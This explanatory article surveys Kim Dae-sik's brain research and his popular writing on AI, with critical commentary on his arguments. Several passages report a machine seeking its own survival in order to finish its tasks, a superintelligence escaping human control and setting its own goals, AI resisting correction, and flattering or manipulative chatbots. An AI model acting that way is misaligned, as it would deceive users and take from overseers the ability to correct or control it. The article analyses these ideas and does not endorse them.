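# Kim Dae-sik on artificial intelligence and the future of humanity

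## Who Kim Dae-sik is and how a brain scientist came to write about AI

Kim Dae-sik (김대식) is a South Korean brain scientist and a professor of electrical engineering at KAIST, the country's national university of science and technology. He also writes popular books on the brain, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI). He publishes his scientific papers under the name Dae-Shik Kim. In his books and columns and on television, he discusses whether machines can understand the world, whether they could become a danger to humanity, and how people will work and live alongside them. His scientific research is narrower and deals with how the visual part of the brain is laid out and how a scanner can measure its activity.

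Kim Dae-sik is easily confused with other KAIST professors. Kim Daesoo (김대수), whose name differs by a single syllable, is in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. KAIST's *Researcher Page* for him lists work on the brain circuits behind innate behaviour, and he too uses AI in his research, which adds to the confusion. Kim Joung-ho, like Kim Dae-sik, is an electrical engineer.

Kim Dae-sik earned his doctorate in Germany in 1994, at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research and the Darmstadt University of Technology, according to KAIST. The addresses on his papers place him at the University of Minnesota's Center for Magnetic Resonance Research in 2000, and at both KAIST and the anatomy and neurobiology department of Boston University's medical school in 2010. He is now a chair professor at KAIST. His laboratory's name translates roughly as "brain reverse engineering and imaging",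 and his department lists his fields as AI and machine learning, multimedia signal processing and biomedical engineering.

### His research on vision and brain imaging

KAIST lists three papers as Kim's representative work, dated 1994, 2000 and 2010. Two of them concern how neurons are arranged in the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. Many of these neurons respond best to edges tilted at one particular angle. Neurons with the same preferred angle sit together in columns running through the depth of the cortex, and the angle usually shifts a little from one column to the next. An orientation preference map shows this arrangement from above.

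Kim and Bonhoeffer (1994), in *Reverse occlusion leads to a precise restoration of orientation preference maps*, studied whether such a map can recover. In a reverse occlusion experiment, researchers keep one eye of a young animal closed until the cortex largely stops responding to it, then open that eye and close the other. The maps regained their original layout precisely, so the early loss of sight had not permanently erased it. Kim was the first author, a position that in biology usually goes to the person who did most of the experimental work.

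The 2000 paper, in *Nature Neuroscience*, examined whether functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) could separate columns barely more than a millimetre apart. This was disputed because fMRI detects nerve activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen that follow it by some seconds. In ten experiments on five cats, Kim, again the first author, and two Minnesota colleagues scanned the anaesthetised animals while they viewed moving stripes at four different angles. In the patch of cortex they chose, columns with the same preference lie about 1.2 to 1.4 millimetres apart. Each pixel of the scan was about 0.16 millimetres wide, which should have been fine enough to separate them.

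The usual fMRI signal could not separate the columns. It rises by about 1.3 per cent, peaks some eight seconds after the stripes appear, and produced nearly the same blurred pattern for every angle. The team attributed this to fresh blood spreading over a wide area and reaching idle columns as well as active ones. A much smaller dip comes before the rise. It reaches its lowest point after about three seconds, at roughly 0.3 per cent below the starting level, probably because the working neurons have used up oxygen that the blood supply has not yet replaced. When the researchers built their maps from the first two seconds after the stripes appeared, separate patches emerged, and the patches for stripes at right angles to each other fell mostly in different places. They estimated that the dip distinguished between columns about 6.5 times better than the later rise did. They could not record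 from single neurons inside the scanner, so they compared their maps with results from older methods. The maps contained "pinwheels", points around which all the preferred angles are arranged in a circle, at about the same density as in optical recordings of exposed cortex.

Kim and his colleagues expected the method to work in humans too, but that has been difficult. Olman (2025), in *Orientation columns in V1 cannot be detected with fMRI*, scanned people at a resolution of 0.6 millimetres and did not find the columns. Those pixels were nearly four times as wide as the ones in the cat scans, so the result does not refute the earlier finding. It is still a useful caution for readers of Kim's popular chapters on "brain reading", since a signal that is clear in an anaesthetised cat may be undetectable in a person.

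The 2010 paper examined where the fMRI signal comes from. Scientists commonly assumed that a rise in the signal meant more activity in local excitatory neurons, the cells that prompt other cells to fire. But this was unproven, as *From the bench to the bedside*, a commentary on the study, explains, and supporting cells, nerve fibres or a mixture of neurons might have been responsible. In *Global and local fMRI signals driven by neurons defined optogenetically by type*, Lee, Durand and colleagues settled the question with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen cells sensitive to light. They used a virus to carry the gene for a light-sensitive protein into excitatory neurons in the motor cortex of rats, then shone blue light on those neurons through an optical fibre while scanning the animals. The signal rose at the spot they lit and followed the familiar time course, starting three to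 six seconds after the light came on. Rats given salt water instead of the virus showed no response.

The same method let the team trace connections. Shining light on the motor cortex produced a delayed signal in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Shining light on the thalamus, where only the incoming fibres from the cortex carried the protein, activated only the cortical cells that send fibres there. Kim's part was modest. He was the sixth of nine authors, and the paper's statement of contributions says he provided information on the animal scanning setup and helped with the figures and the writing.

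The three papers are about vision and brain imaging, and none deals with AI safety. This research gives Kim first-hand knowledge of how the cortex processes visual information and how imprecise the tools for observing it still are. It gives him no special authority on how AI systems will behave or how people might keep control of them, so his claims on those subjects have to rest on their arguments.

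### From brains to machines

Kim treats AI as an extension of his own subject, most clearly in his introductory book on brain science. Librairie Coréenne, a seller of Korean books, gives the table of contents and a number of extracts in English in *Your brain, the brain of the future*. The opening chapters cover vision, emotion and memory. The last one starts with reading signals out of the brain and writing memories into it, then goes on to machines that learn, machines that exchange emotions and machines that are conscious of themselves. Kim remarks there that AI always comes up when people discuss the future of applied brain science. Early in the book, he recalls being surprised by how unremarkable a brain looked when he first saw one. It was a lump of meat weighing a kilogram and a half, yet people use it to think about the laws of the universe and build artificial intelligence.

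The history of the technology also helps explain Kim's move into AI. For decades programmers tried, mostly without success, to describe the world to computers in logic and mathematics. With deep learning, engineers instead built artificial neural networks, loosely modelled on the brain, that learned from examples. According to the publisher's summary in Librairie Coréenne's *Kim Dae-sik's keywords*, Kim thinks future historians will call this the era when machines began to understand the world. One of deep learning's early successes was recognising objects in pictures, a problem closely related to the visual cortex, which Kim had spent his career studying.

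### The terms he uses

Kim divides AI into two kinds. In *Your Brain, the Brain of the Future*, he defines weak AI as AI that sees the world and recognises information at a level similar to a human's. Strong AI also has "independence, mind, and free will". People in Korea use the terms a little more loosely in popular debate, where weak AI means any machine that does set tasks well but has no will or goals of its own, and strong AI means a machine with human-level general ability and a will or self. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the terms in 1980, meant something else. For him, strong AI was the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and weak AI was the claim that computers are useful tools for studying minds.

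Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every kind of intellectual task a human can, including the work of any lawyer or chemist. A program that could do all this but wanted nothing would be AGI, though not strong AI as Kim defines it. Popular writing often uses the two terms interchangeably, and an argument that begins with what machines will be able to do can become one about what they will want without anyone noticing. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that surpasses human intelligence. Kim has in mind a gap so wide that people could not follow the machine's explanations.

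"Autonomy" is similarly ambiguous. An engineer who calls a delivery robot autonomous usually means that it carries out a given goal without step-by-step instruction. In Kim's definition of strong AI, independence means the ability to choose one's own goals, which is a far stronger property.

Generative AI produces new text, images or other data, whereas earlier systems mainly classified existing data. In a preface included among the extracts in Librairie Coréenne's *The Post-AI World*, Kim writes that until recently AI worked out of sight, picking out products for an online shop or sending the nearest taxi, whereas generative AI turns out finished work in quantity. He had already written in *Keywords* about an older form of generative AI, the generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks are trained against each other. One produces candidates, such as pictures of faces, and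 the other tries to reject the poor ones, so the first has to improve. The chatbots that came later instead predict text piece by piece.

Expectations about AGI have changed a good deal during Kim's time as a commentator. In 2021 Asia Business Daily's *Does Humanity Have Confidence It Won't Become AI's 'Prey'?* introduced the idea with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's forecast that machines about as intelligent as a 20-year-old would arrive in the 2030s or 2040s. By the time Kim's own book on AGI came out, his publisher wrote that technology companies were promising it within five years.

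### His main books

- *Human vs Machine* is his book on AI from the time of the 2016 match in Seoul, in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.
- *Your Brain, the Brain of the Future* is the introduction to brain science described above, with its closing chapter on thinking machines.
- *Kim Dae-sik's Keywords*, from about 2021, is a set of 34 short essays written during the Covid pandemic, on subjects that run from loneliness and death to machines. The publisher names *Human vs Machine* and another title, *The Big Question*, as his earlier bestsellers.
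- *The Post-AI World*, in its Korean edition of 2023, carries the preface by Kim. The book itself is by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, and its arguments are theirs.
- *AGI, Angel or Devil?*, the latest of these books, considers what would follow if AGI were close.

A publisher's description is weaker evidence of what Kim thinks than a passage from one of his books. The blurb for Librairie Coréenne's *AGI, Angel or Devil?* includes the phrase "rampaging, wild technology" and the question of whether humans will hand over control of the Earth. This language is meant to sell the book, and Kim may not put the matter that way himself.

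### Columns, lectures and television

Besides his books, Kim writes columns for the newspaper Asia Economy, which publishes in English as the Asia Business Daily. He also appears on television and YouTube, and discusses AI and art with the choreographer Kim Hye-yeon in a series of conversations called "AI, Human and Art". A column has room for a qualified argument, but a line that gets a laugh on a talk show may not have been meant as a forecast, so these settings call for different kinds of reading.

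He also lectures at his own university. On 8 September 2025 he spoke on "The Joy of Creating Thinking Machines", the first talk in a series that KAIST announced in *A World Led by Scientists and Engineers*. The organisers asked professors to talk about the pleasure they take in their research, to encourage students and young people drawn to science and engineering.

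## What brains can understand and what machines might

In *The Secrets of the Universe AI Will Discover, Humans May Not Understand*, one of his newspaper columns, Kim suggests that the more a creature understands, the more accurately it can predict events and make choices that help it survive. Most of the future resembles the past, so prediction begins with memory. Kim compares the human brain to a 100-gigabyte hard drive among one-megabyte drives. More storage let humans find patterns in longer stretches of the past. He attributes this to humans having the largest brains relative to body size, which is not quite right, since tree shrews have a higher ratio. Humans stand out only when the comparison accounts for small animals' tendency to have proportionally large brains.

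The first patterns people noticed were cycles. Zebras come to the river every morning, so a hunter can hide there and wait. But lightning and falling fruit do not follow a schedule. In Kim's account, people dealt with such events by understanding cause and effect, which let them act instead of waiting. They struck flint to make fire, shook trees to bring down fruit and used bait to catch fish.

This distinction is the strongest part of his account. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from long records without knowing what an eclipse was. If we know a cause, we can also predict what will happen if we interfere. Someone who has noticed that a barometer falls before a storm can predict the storm, but cannot prevent it by holding the needle still.

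Kim also thinks people overuse the idea of cause. According to the extracts from *Keywords* at Librairie Coréenne, the idea was a tool for things people could see and touch, and the brain expects one simple cause for each effect. A pandemic has too many interacting causes to fit that expectation, so people ask who benefits from it and end up with conspiracy theories. In the column he traces myths and religions to the same habit, and says modern science continues the effort with mathematics and experiments in place of faith and tradition. He then asks whether AI might take over that effort, and whether science will be done without humans in the future.

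### Transformers as finders of hidden rules

The machines Kim has in mind are built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. In *AGI, Angel or Devil?*, excerpted by Librairie Coréenne, he calls transformers a powerful way to discover rules we did not know existed, "rules for all combinations". He also credits them with the shift from recognising data to generating it.

A text transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In a step called attention, the network scores how relevant the earlier tokens are to each token, then uses a weighted mixture of the earlier tokens' numbers to update that token's own. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", attention can carry information from "trophy" to "it". The network repeats this through many layers and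 predicts the next token. During training, an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error.

Kim's description needs some correction. Attention compares tokens in pairs, and only within the text the model can process at once, which is far short of "all combinations". "Rules" is also imprecise. Training produces billions of numbers that together reproduce regularities in the data, including accidental ones, and nobody can read a list of rules from them. Generative AI predates the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The generative adversarial networks that Kim described in *Keywords* date from 2014. Engineers also use transformers to classify data as well as generate it.

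The larger gap is between noticing a regularity and knowing its cause. A network trained only to predict text is like the hunter who has noticed the zebras. It can learn a lot about causes from what people write, but to find a cause that nobody has described, it would usually need to change something and observe the result. Kim allows for this in his column by imagining AI that controls telescopes and particle accelerators and designs its own experiments. The accelerator suits his argument better, because a telescope can only be used to observe.

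### Ants and relativity

In the last chapter of *AGI, Angel or Devil?*, Kim argues that human understanding is limited. Our brains are the product of chance evolution, which probably made them "just enough to survive", and he doubts that such a brain can explain everything in the universe. An AI's "brain", by contrast, can grow infinitely, so he expects an ASI to understand causal relationships more deeply than we do. Even if it explained them, we might not follow, just as ants will never understand the theory of relativity however much humans explain it. In the column, he uses quantum mechanics as the example instead of relativity.

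The premise about evolution is plausible, but it does not establish a limit on what people can understand. None of our ancestors survived by understanding relativity, yet people with much the same brains worked it out. Writing preserves what people would otherwise forget. Algebra lets a physicist calculate the orbit of Mercury in a curved spacetime that nobody can picture. Instruments detect things our senses cannot, as in Kim's own cat experiments, which relied on a scanner to detect changes in blood oxygen. A theory of what people can understand has to include what they can do with these aids, working together over generations.

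Kim could answer that all this help has to pass through language. In *Keywords* he says language has a lower resolution than perception, and elsewhere he complains that it is slow. Mathematical notation removes much of the vagueness but does not speed up reading. An explanation could therefore take longer than a human lifetime to read, even if every step were easy.

His premise about machines is too strong as stated. No machine can be enlarged infinitely, because chips need power and signals take time to travel. Extra intelligence also helps less with some problems than with others. In weather forecasting, small measurement errors grow so quickly that even a perfect model couldn't predict the details more than a few weeks ahead. But Kim's argument requires only a machine much more capable than a brain, which is far easier to accept.

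The ant comparison is the weakest step. An ant has no language in which to receive an explanation and cannot notice that it is missing one, whereas a person can follow any explicit series of steps, given enough time and paper. The physicist David Deutsch argues from this kind of generality that people can in principle understand anything that is understandable. The philosopher Colin McGinn, however, thinks a mind may be unable to form certain concepts at all, in which case extra time and paper would not help. Kim sides with McGinn without arguing for that view. His comparison illustrates what such a limit would be like, but he gives no reason to think that we would stand to an ASI as ants stand to us.

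His definition of understanding raises another problem. Suppose an AI gave us a formula that predicted earthquakes perfectly, but nobody could say why it worked. If understanding is accurate prediction, we would understand earthquakes very well. If we still would not understand them, understanding involves more than prediction, and Kim has to say what it is before he can claim that we will never have it.

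"Cannot understand" is also ambiguous. It may mean that no human could ever form the necessary ideas, as the comparison with ants suggests, or only that nobody has understood yet, perhaps because the explanation is too long. A mathematical proof from November 2026 illustrates the difference.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. It concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex values of *s*. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only on the vertical line where the real part of *s* is ½. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of *x*.

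On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with no human-readable paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at twenty pages a day.

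Checking the proof took about a day and didn't require anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the statement and the proof as correct. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and that its final theorem matched the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. They also ran the proof through several independently written checkers, in case one had a fault. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check on university computers. The proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second checking program accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind the results.

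A few days later, on 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein found that it also passed every check. Sernau's group also posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as long as the compact one, so a shorter proof is evidently not always easier to read. Formal proofs are usually longer than human ones, and Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, calls the ratio the "de Bruijn factor". Nobody can calculate that factor for this proof until someone writes a human version.

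Understanding is further behind, but it has begun. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements in classical terms, none of which it yet proves outright. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument in an illustrated map with fourteen components. The difficult part is showing that, throughout long stretches of the number line, certain sums over the primes stay below a bound close to the square root of the number reached. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sums above that bound, so there cannot be one. Because the zeros are symmetric about the line, there are none to the left either.

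Alpöge can also explain what surprised him, as an ant could not with relativity. An older argument by Stepanov, for a related problem about functions, depends on how many times a function vanishes at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. He and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested chaining together about √*X* theta lifts. Alpöge expects this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

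The proof uses familiar mathematics, which also counts against "never". The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from *Quanta Magazine*, says it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in Claude's argument. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching more deeply than any person could. Zador says he is no mathematician, and the comparison undersells the ideas that astonished Alpöge. But if he is broadly right, human readers already have the concepts they need, and the obstacle is the amount of mathematics.

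Part of Kim's prediction has still come true. People now have very good reason to believe a theorem whose proof nobody fully understands, and Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are and puts this one last. The proof can be digested further. Alpöge expects massive simplification, and says he has "just taken a step" and now intends to understand the argument and explain it.

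A readable text does not guarantee understanding either. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on an earlier AI result, OpenAI's solution of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They showed that the machine-checked proof did not match the written one published with it, so a reader could study the written proof carefully without learning why the checked one works. If an ASI ever explains its discoveries to us, we will have the same difficulty telling whether the explanation is the real one.

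The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether such results mean that mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. It might be if mathematicians wanted only to know which statements are true, but Alpöge's plans suggest that they want more. Kim's claim, however, is about causes in nature, where there is no equivalent of Lean. Scientists would have to test an AI's theory by its predictions, and a theory can predict well for years before it fails.

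### Reality and the self as the brain's constructions

Kim thinks humans understand the world indirectly. The philosophical side of his writing, which includes *Big Question* (김대식의 빅퀘스천) and *Metaverse Sapiens*, deals with consciousness, the self and reality, and he explains the neuroscience behind it in *Your Brain, the Brain of the Future*. In the extracts at Librairie Coréenne, he calls the brain a lifelong prisoner in the dark prison of the skull. It receives only spikes, the electrical pulses of nerve cells, and has to work out from them whether the eyes are pointing at an apple or a banana. In *Keywords* he concludes that the world we see is an output of the brain. Since no two brains are identical, each of us sees a slightly different world, and we don't notice because we all use the same coarse words to describe what we see.

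Most neuroscientists would accept that perception involves interpretation, and optical illusions are good evidence for it. Kim goes further and says that the brain "cannot know reality", which does not follow. A pilot flying through cloud learns the plane's height only from instruments, but still knows it if the instruments are reliable. Kim also relies on such knowledge, since everything he says about spikes and skulls comes from researchers who studied brains through their own perception.

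In *Keywords*, Kim moves from different perceptions to "multiple realities" and then to multiple truths. The philosopher David Chalmers, by contrast, argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual reality is genuine reality, which adds to what is real without making truth depend on the observer. Two people in the same virtual room can disagree about how many chairs it contains, and one of them can be wrong.

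Kim is more careful about consciousness. He can measure how your neurons respond to a colour, but his only reason to believe that you see it is that you say so. A mind is an internal property that only its owner can feel. This problem is harder with machines than he lets on. Other people can tell us what they feel, and they have brains much like our own. A chatbot has learned from a vast amount of human writing about inner experience, so it could produce the same words whether or not it felt anything. Kim predicts in the same book that conscious machines will want to keep their minds, but by his own account nobody could be sure when a machine had become conscious.

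Kim says the self "doesn't actually exist". In his view, people remember their choices, justify them afterwards and connect them as if one person had made them all. He says that he and the man he was 20 years ago are completely different people. This makes it odd that he expects an advanced machine to want a self more than anything else.

### Would an AI want a self of its own?

That suggestion comes from *Will AI Also Try to Have a Unique Self?*, an earlier column in the same series. Kim asks what a machine cleverer than us would want, starting with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, which runs from biological needs through safety, love and esteem to self-actualisation. Machines have no biological needs, he says, and love and esteem would mean nothing to them. But they would have a reason to seek safety, even if they felt no fear of death, because a machine that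 stopped existing could not finish its tasks.

Kim approaches self-actualisation through communication. People think quickly but can share their thoughts only through slow, ambiguous language. He suggests that an independent "I" may have developed because so much of each person's thinking never reached the group. AIs could share all their knowledge and experience perfectly as soon as they connected, which would make them identical. Ants cannot conceive of an individual self beyond the colony, but an AI would inevitably know that such selves are possible. A future AI might therefore most desire a unique self, separate from other AIs. Kim pictures a machine that contemplates and meditates to acquire one, rather than the killer robot of *The Terminator*.

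The claim about identical AIs needs qualifying, because two copies of a program can be identical but still separate, and they begin to differ as soon as they receive different inputs. Many copies of one chatbot model already hold separate conversations at the same time. Perfect sharing between different models is also harder than Kim implies, because the internal numbers of one neural network generally have no meaning in another.

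The serious gap in Kim's argument comes at the end, where he moves from an AI that can conceive of having a self to one that wants it. People can conceive of becoming monks without wanting to. His argument about safety does supply a motive, because survival helps a machine complete its tasks, and it works for a machine that is autonomous only in carrying out a goal it was given. The argument about the self requires a machine that chooses its own goals, and Kim does not say where those goals would come from. Maslow's concept of self-actualisation cannot fill the gap, because he meant fulfilling one's potential, which does not require being different from everyone else. Kim also sets aside love and esteem as meaningless to machines, without explaining why self-actualisation would be meaningful to them.

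There are ways to repair the argument. A group of AIs that all made the same mistakes would be bad at catching them, so an AI might keep some of its experience separate to do its work better. It would then value difference as a means, much as it values survival. An AI trained on human writing might also pick up the high value many people place on individuality. Kim himself suggested that an AI's identity could come from people. Asia Economy's *Professor Kim Dae-sik* (2023) reports that, at a forum for women leaders, he likened AI to a child and urged the women to nurture it and give it an identity. On that view, what an AI wants would depend a good deal on how people trained it, which researchers could investigate by comparing systems with different training.

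## Superintelligence and the danger to humanity

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. Five months earlier, people had expected computers to take at least another decade to master Go. AlphaGo had improved partly by playing millions of games against itself. Le Roux (2016), in *Rise of the Machines*, collected experts' reactions when AlphaGo led 3–0. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the speed of progress made the long-term outcome a more urgent question, and called for a new field of research to keep powerful systems under human control. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist in Paris, welcomed the result and saw no reason to talk about fear.

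Many South Koreans were nevertheless afraid. Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, mentions news reports that the match had increased their fear of AI. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a professor of computing at KAIST, recalled in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* that newspaper coverage had suddenly introduced a great many people to AI. He thought there was a gap between those reports and the real technology.

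### From *Human vs Machine* to *AGI, Angel or Devil?*

Kim Dae-sik's *Human vs Machine* dates from this period and discusses the difference between weak and strong AI. AlphaGo was weak AI by Kim's definition. It found moves that astonished professionals, but its engineers had given it the goal of winning and it could not choose another. Under this distinction, weak AI is dangerous mainly because of how people use it, and only strong AI could turn against us for reasons of its own.

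Choi Jaesik, an AI researcher at the science university UNIST, defined strong AI differently. In an interview after the match, he explained that it could solve any problem without someone first narrowing down the field. His definition does not mention a will. *The Problem of Distinction Between 'weak AI' and 'strong AI'* (2017), a Korean philosophy paper, criticises two assumptions behind the different versions of the distinction: that humans and machines are opposed species, and that intelligence forms a ladder from weak to strong. Anyone who accepts both will tend to see a stronger machine as a rival. The paper is not about Kim, but his title also presents humans and machines as rivals.

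By August 2025, when *AGI, Angel or Devil?* came out, Kim was writing about AGI and ASI, terms that describe what a machine can do. In the extracts at Librairie Coréenne, he says that for 50 years only experts had any practical experience of AI, so people imagined little beyond self-driving cars and killer robots. Then ChatGPT let anyone use AI in ordinary language, a change he compares to Mosaic, the 1993 browser that opened the web to the public. South Koreans had watched AlphaGo play, but they talk to ChatGPT themselves, and Kim's newer worries are about what happens in those conversations.

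Kim was still interested in rank in his October 2024 column, where he wrote that intelligence has always been power on Earth. He defined power as the ability to impose something unwanted on others, and gave the example that people can fry chickens against the chickens' will because people are cleverer. He suggested that if the Earth had a constitution, its first sentence would let the smartest being change the planet as it liked.

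The biologist Choi Jaecheon had already questioned this picture that July, when Kim and the choreographer Kim Hye-yeon interviewed him for Asia Economy's *Evolutionary Biologist Choi Jaecheon Talks About AI and Humans*. Termites build towers that stay within two degrees of the same temperature in the Australian heat, while a person left in that desert would soon die. Choi also thinks humans may owe their success as much to cooperation as to cleverness. He suspects that people fear AI because they unconsciously remember how they have treated other animals. These points weaken the rule that the cleverest always dominates, but they are less reassuring about a machine that could also cooperate, with people or with copies of itself.

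### The golden hour

Doctors call the short period after a serious injury, when treatment is most likely to save the patient, the "golden hour". In the introduction to *AGI, Angel or Devil?*, Kim writes that we may now be in the last, extremely brief golden hour before AGI fully emerges. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. AGI may arrive soon.
2. We do not know whether people will be able to control it.
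3. The time left to influence the outcome is short.
4. Imagining a utopia now would not make one any better, but if we meet a dystopia unprepared, "the price will be bitter".
5. We should therefore prepare for the worst.

Kim states the first two steps cautiously. He says AGI "could" bring utopia or dystopia, and he mentions the misuse of technology and the loss of human status alongside the problem of control. On the same page, the publisher's copy is much more confident. In it, the publisher promises "the greatest era in history" but also says that a superintelligence would immediately escape human control and set its own goals. The publisher also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as warning that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could soon end the human era. Hinton's words in Asia Economy's *Hinton "Will Take Away Human Control" vs Kaplan "SF Fantasy"* were milder.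 He spoke of a concern that AI might seize control.

The claim that AGI may be near has become easier to accept since the book appeared. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for generations, and they often finished software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. These abilities still do not cover every intellectual task a human can do, but Kim's argument requires only a serious possibility that AGI is near.

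The claim that the golden hour is short needs separate support, because people usually keep correcting a technology after it arrives. Cars were on the road for decades before seat belts became standard. AGI would be different if it could resist correction, or if governments and companies came to depend on it so heavily that they could no longer switch it off. Either is possible, but if neither happened, the golden hour would last well beyond the arrival of AGI.

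Kim's comparison of utopia and dystopia resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because belief costs little and could gain everything. If preparation were free, Kim would clearly be right: it would help in a bad future and do no harm in a good one. But preparation has a cost, so we have to ask how likely the disaster is and how much the preparation would help. Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cost *L*, and that preparing costs *c* and would prevent a fraction *r* of such disasters. On average, preparing is worthwhile if

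*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

With a 5 per cent chance of disaster and a measure that would work one time in five, we should be willing to pay up to 1 per cent of the loss. The argument has force because that is an enormous amount if the loss is the end of humanity. Yet *r* can also be negative. One government might prepare by racing to build AGI before a hostile country does, leaving its engineers less time to make the system safe. Another might prepare by halting research, and lose medicines that would have saved lives. "Prepare for the worst" does not help us choose between these policies, whereas doctors in a real golden hour know what treatment to give.

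Kim is also too quick to dismiss hopeful thinking. "If we assume a utopia now," he writes, there is nothing more we can do. That is true of someone who takes a good outcome for granted, but not of someone who thinks it is likely and wants to bring it about. A government that expects AI to create great wealth has to decide who will own it and how to tax it. In The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Junpyo, CEO of SBVA*, from February 2026, Kim's guest Lee, a venture capitalist, made a similar point. He told Kim that society could become more prosperous, but that this "requires preparation and deliberate design". Pessimism can also make people passive, if they conclude that nothing will help. Kim has a good case against complacency, but it does not show that planning should start from the worst outcome.

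### Chickens, pets and what a machine would want

In the last chapter of the book, Kim asks what AI will eventually expect from humans, rather than the usual question of what AI should do for humanity. It might find us necessary, meaningless or amusing. He says we keep pets that are of no practical use because we like having them, which raises the question of whether we would want to be kept for the same reason.

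The pet is a useful addition to the chicken in his column. A dog and a chicken are both less intelligent than their owner, but the owner feeds one and eats the other. Intelligence gives the owner the power to do either, and which one happens depends on what the owner wants. We therefore could not infer from a machine's superior intelligence how it would treat us. The comparison also shows that more than survival is at stake. A dog may live longer and more comfortably than a wolf, but someone else decides where it lives and whether it has puppies. People in that position could be safe and well fed and still have lost control of their future.

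The comparison leaves out how people came to like dogs. People bred dogs over thousands of years to be friendly and responsive, and humans already tended to care for small, helpless creatures. A machine would have no such history, so we could not count on its affection. But engineers have a great deal of influence over what an AI system is like, whereas wolves had none over human psychology. Choi worried in his conversation with Kim that machines might not want to coexist with us, given how we have treated nature. That would follow only if a machine judged us by that record and cared about it, and neither comes automatically with intelligence.

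### Cult leaders instead of killer robots

Kim doubts that the danger will look like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. In the book, he says we really need to worry about AI that behaves like a cult leader and "gaslights" us, manipulating people until they no longer trust their own judgement. According to Le Roux, the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned a year before the AlphaGo match that computers might "out-manipulate" humans and perhaps subdue them with weapons humans could not understand. Kim considers manipulation a more realistic danger than such weapons.

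There is good reason to agree with him. A killer robot needs a body, a supply of energy and a way past armed opposition, while a manipulative chatbot needs only people who trust it, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots. Unlike a human cult leader, a chatbot could isolate someone and feed their delusions without wanting anything. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement and praise highly, so training can produce a flattering chatbot that nobody intended. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of ChatGPT's models because the update had made the model too flattering and it was endorsing users' bad ideas.

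Kim's own evidence is less convincing. He cites data on people who would like to date an AI, which may show that they are open to attachment but not that AI misleads them. He also does not estimate how likely either danger is. The two could overlap, because a system trying to gain power might well begin by persuading people to help it.

### A joke about manners and a forecast about autonomy

On 14 May 2026 Kim appeared on *Problem Child in House*, an entertainment programme on the South Korean channel KBS2. *You Should Use Honorifics with ChatGPT* (An, 2026) reports that he called his advice to use honorifics with AI his biggest mistake on YouTube and said he should have been the only one to do it. Korean verb endings mark respect, so anyone typing to ChatGPT in Korean has to choose between polite and casual speech. Kim said the advice was "half a joke and half serious", because politeness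 might improve one's chances of surviving if AI ever took over the world.

Kim's remark is partly a joke, since good manners would give him an advantage only if everyone else was rude. Taken seriously, it would require a machine that remembered how each person had spoken to it and cared about being respected. Kim had written in his column that esteem would mean nothing to a machine, so he has no reason to expect it to reward politeness. The remark expresses unease about the future, and An's headline makes it sound more like advice than it was.

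Later in the programme, Hong Jin-kyung, another cast member, said she had become annoyed with ChatGPT and that it had suddenly responded with emotion. Kim replied that AI may also have autonomy "in three to five years", which would mean between 2029 and 2031. He did not say which kind of autonomy he meant.

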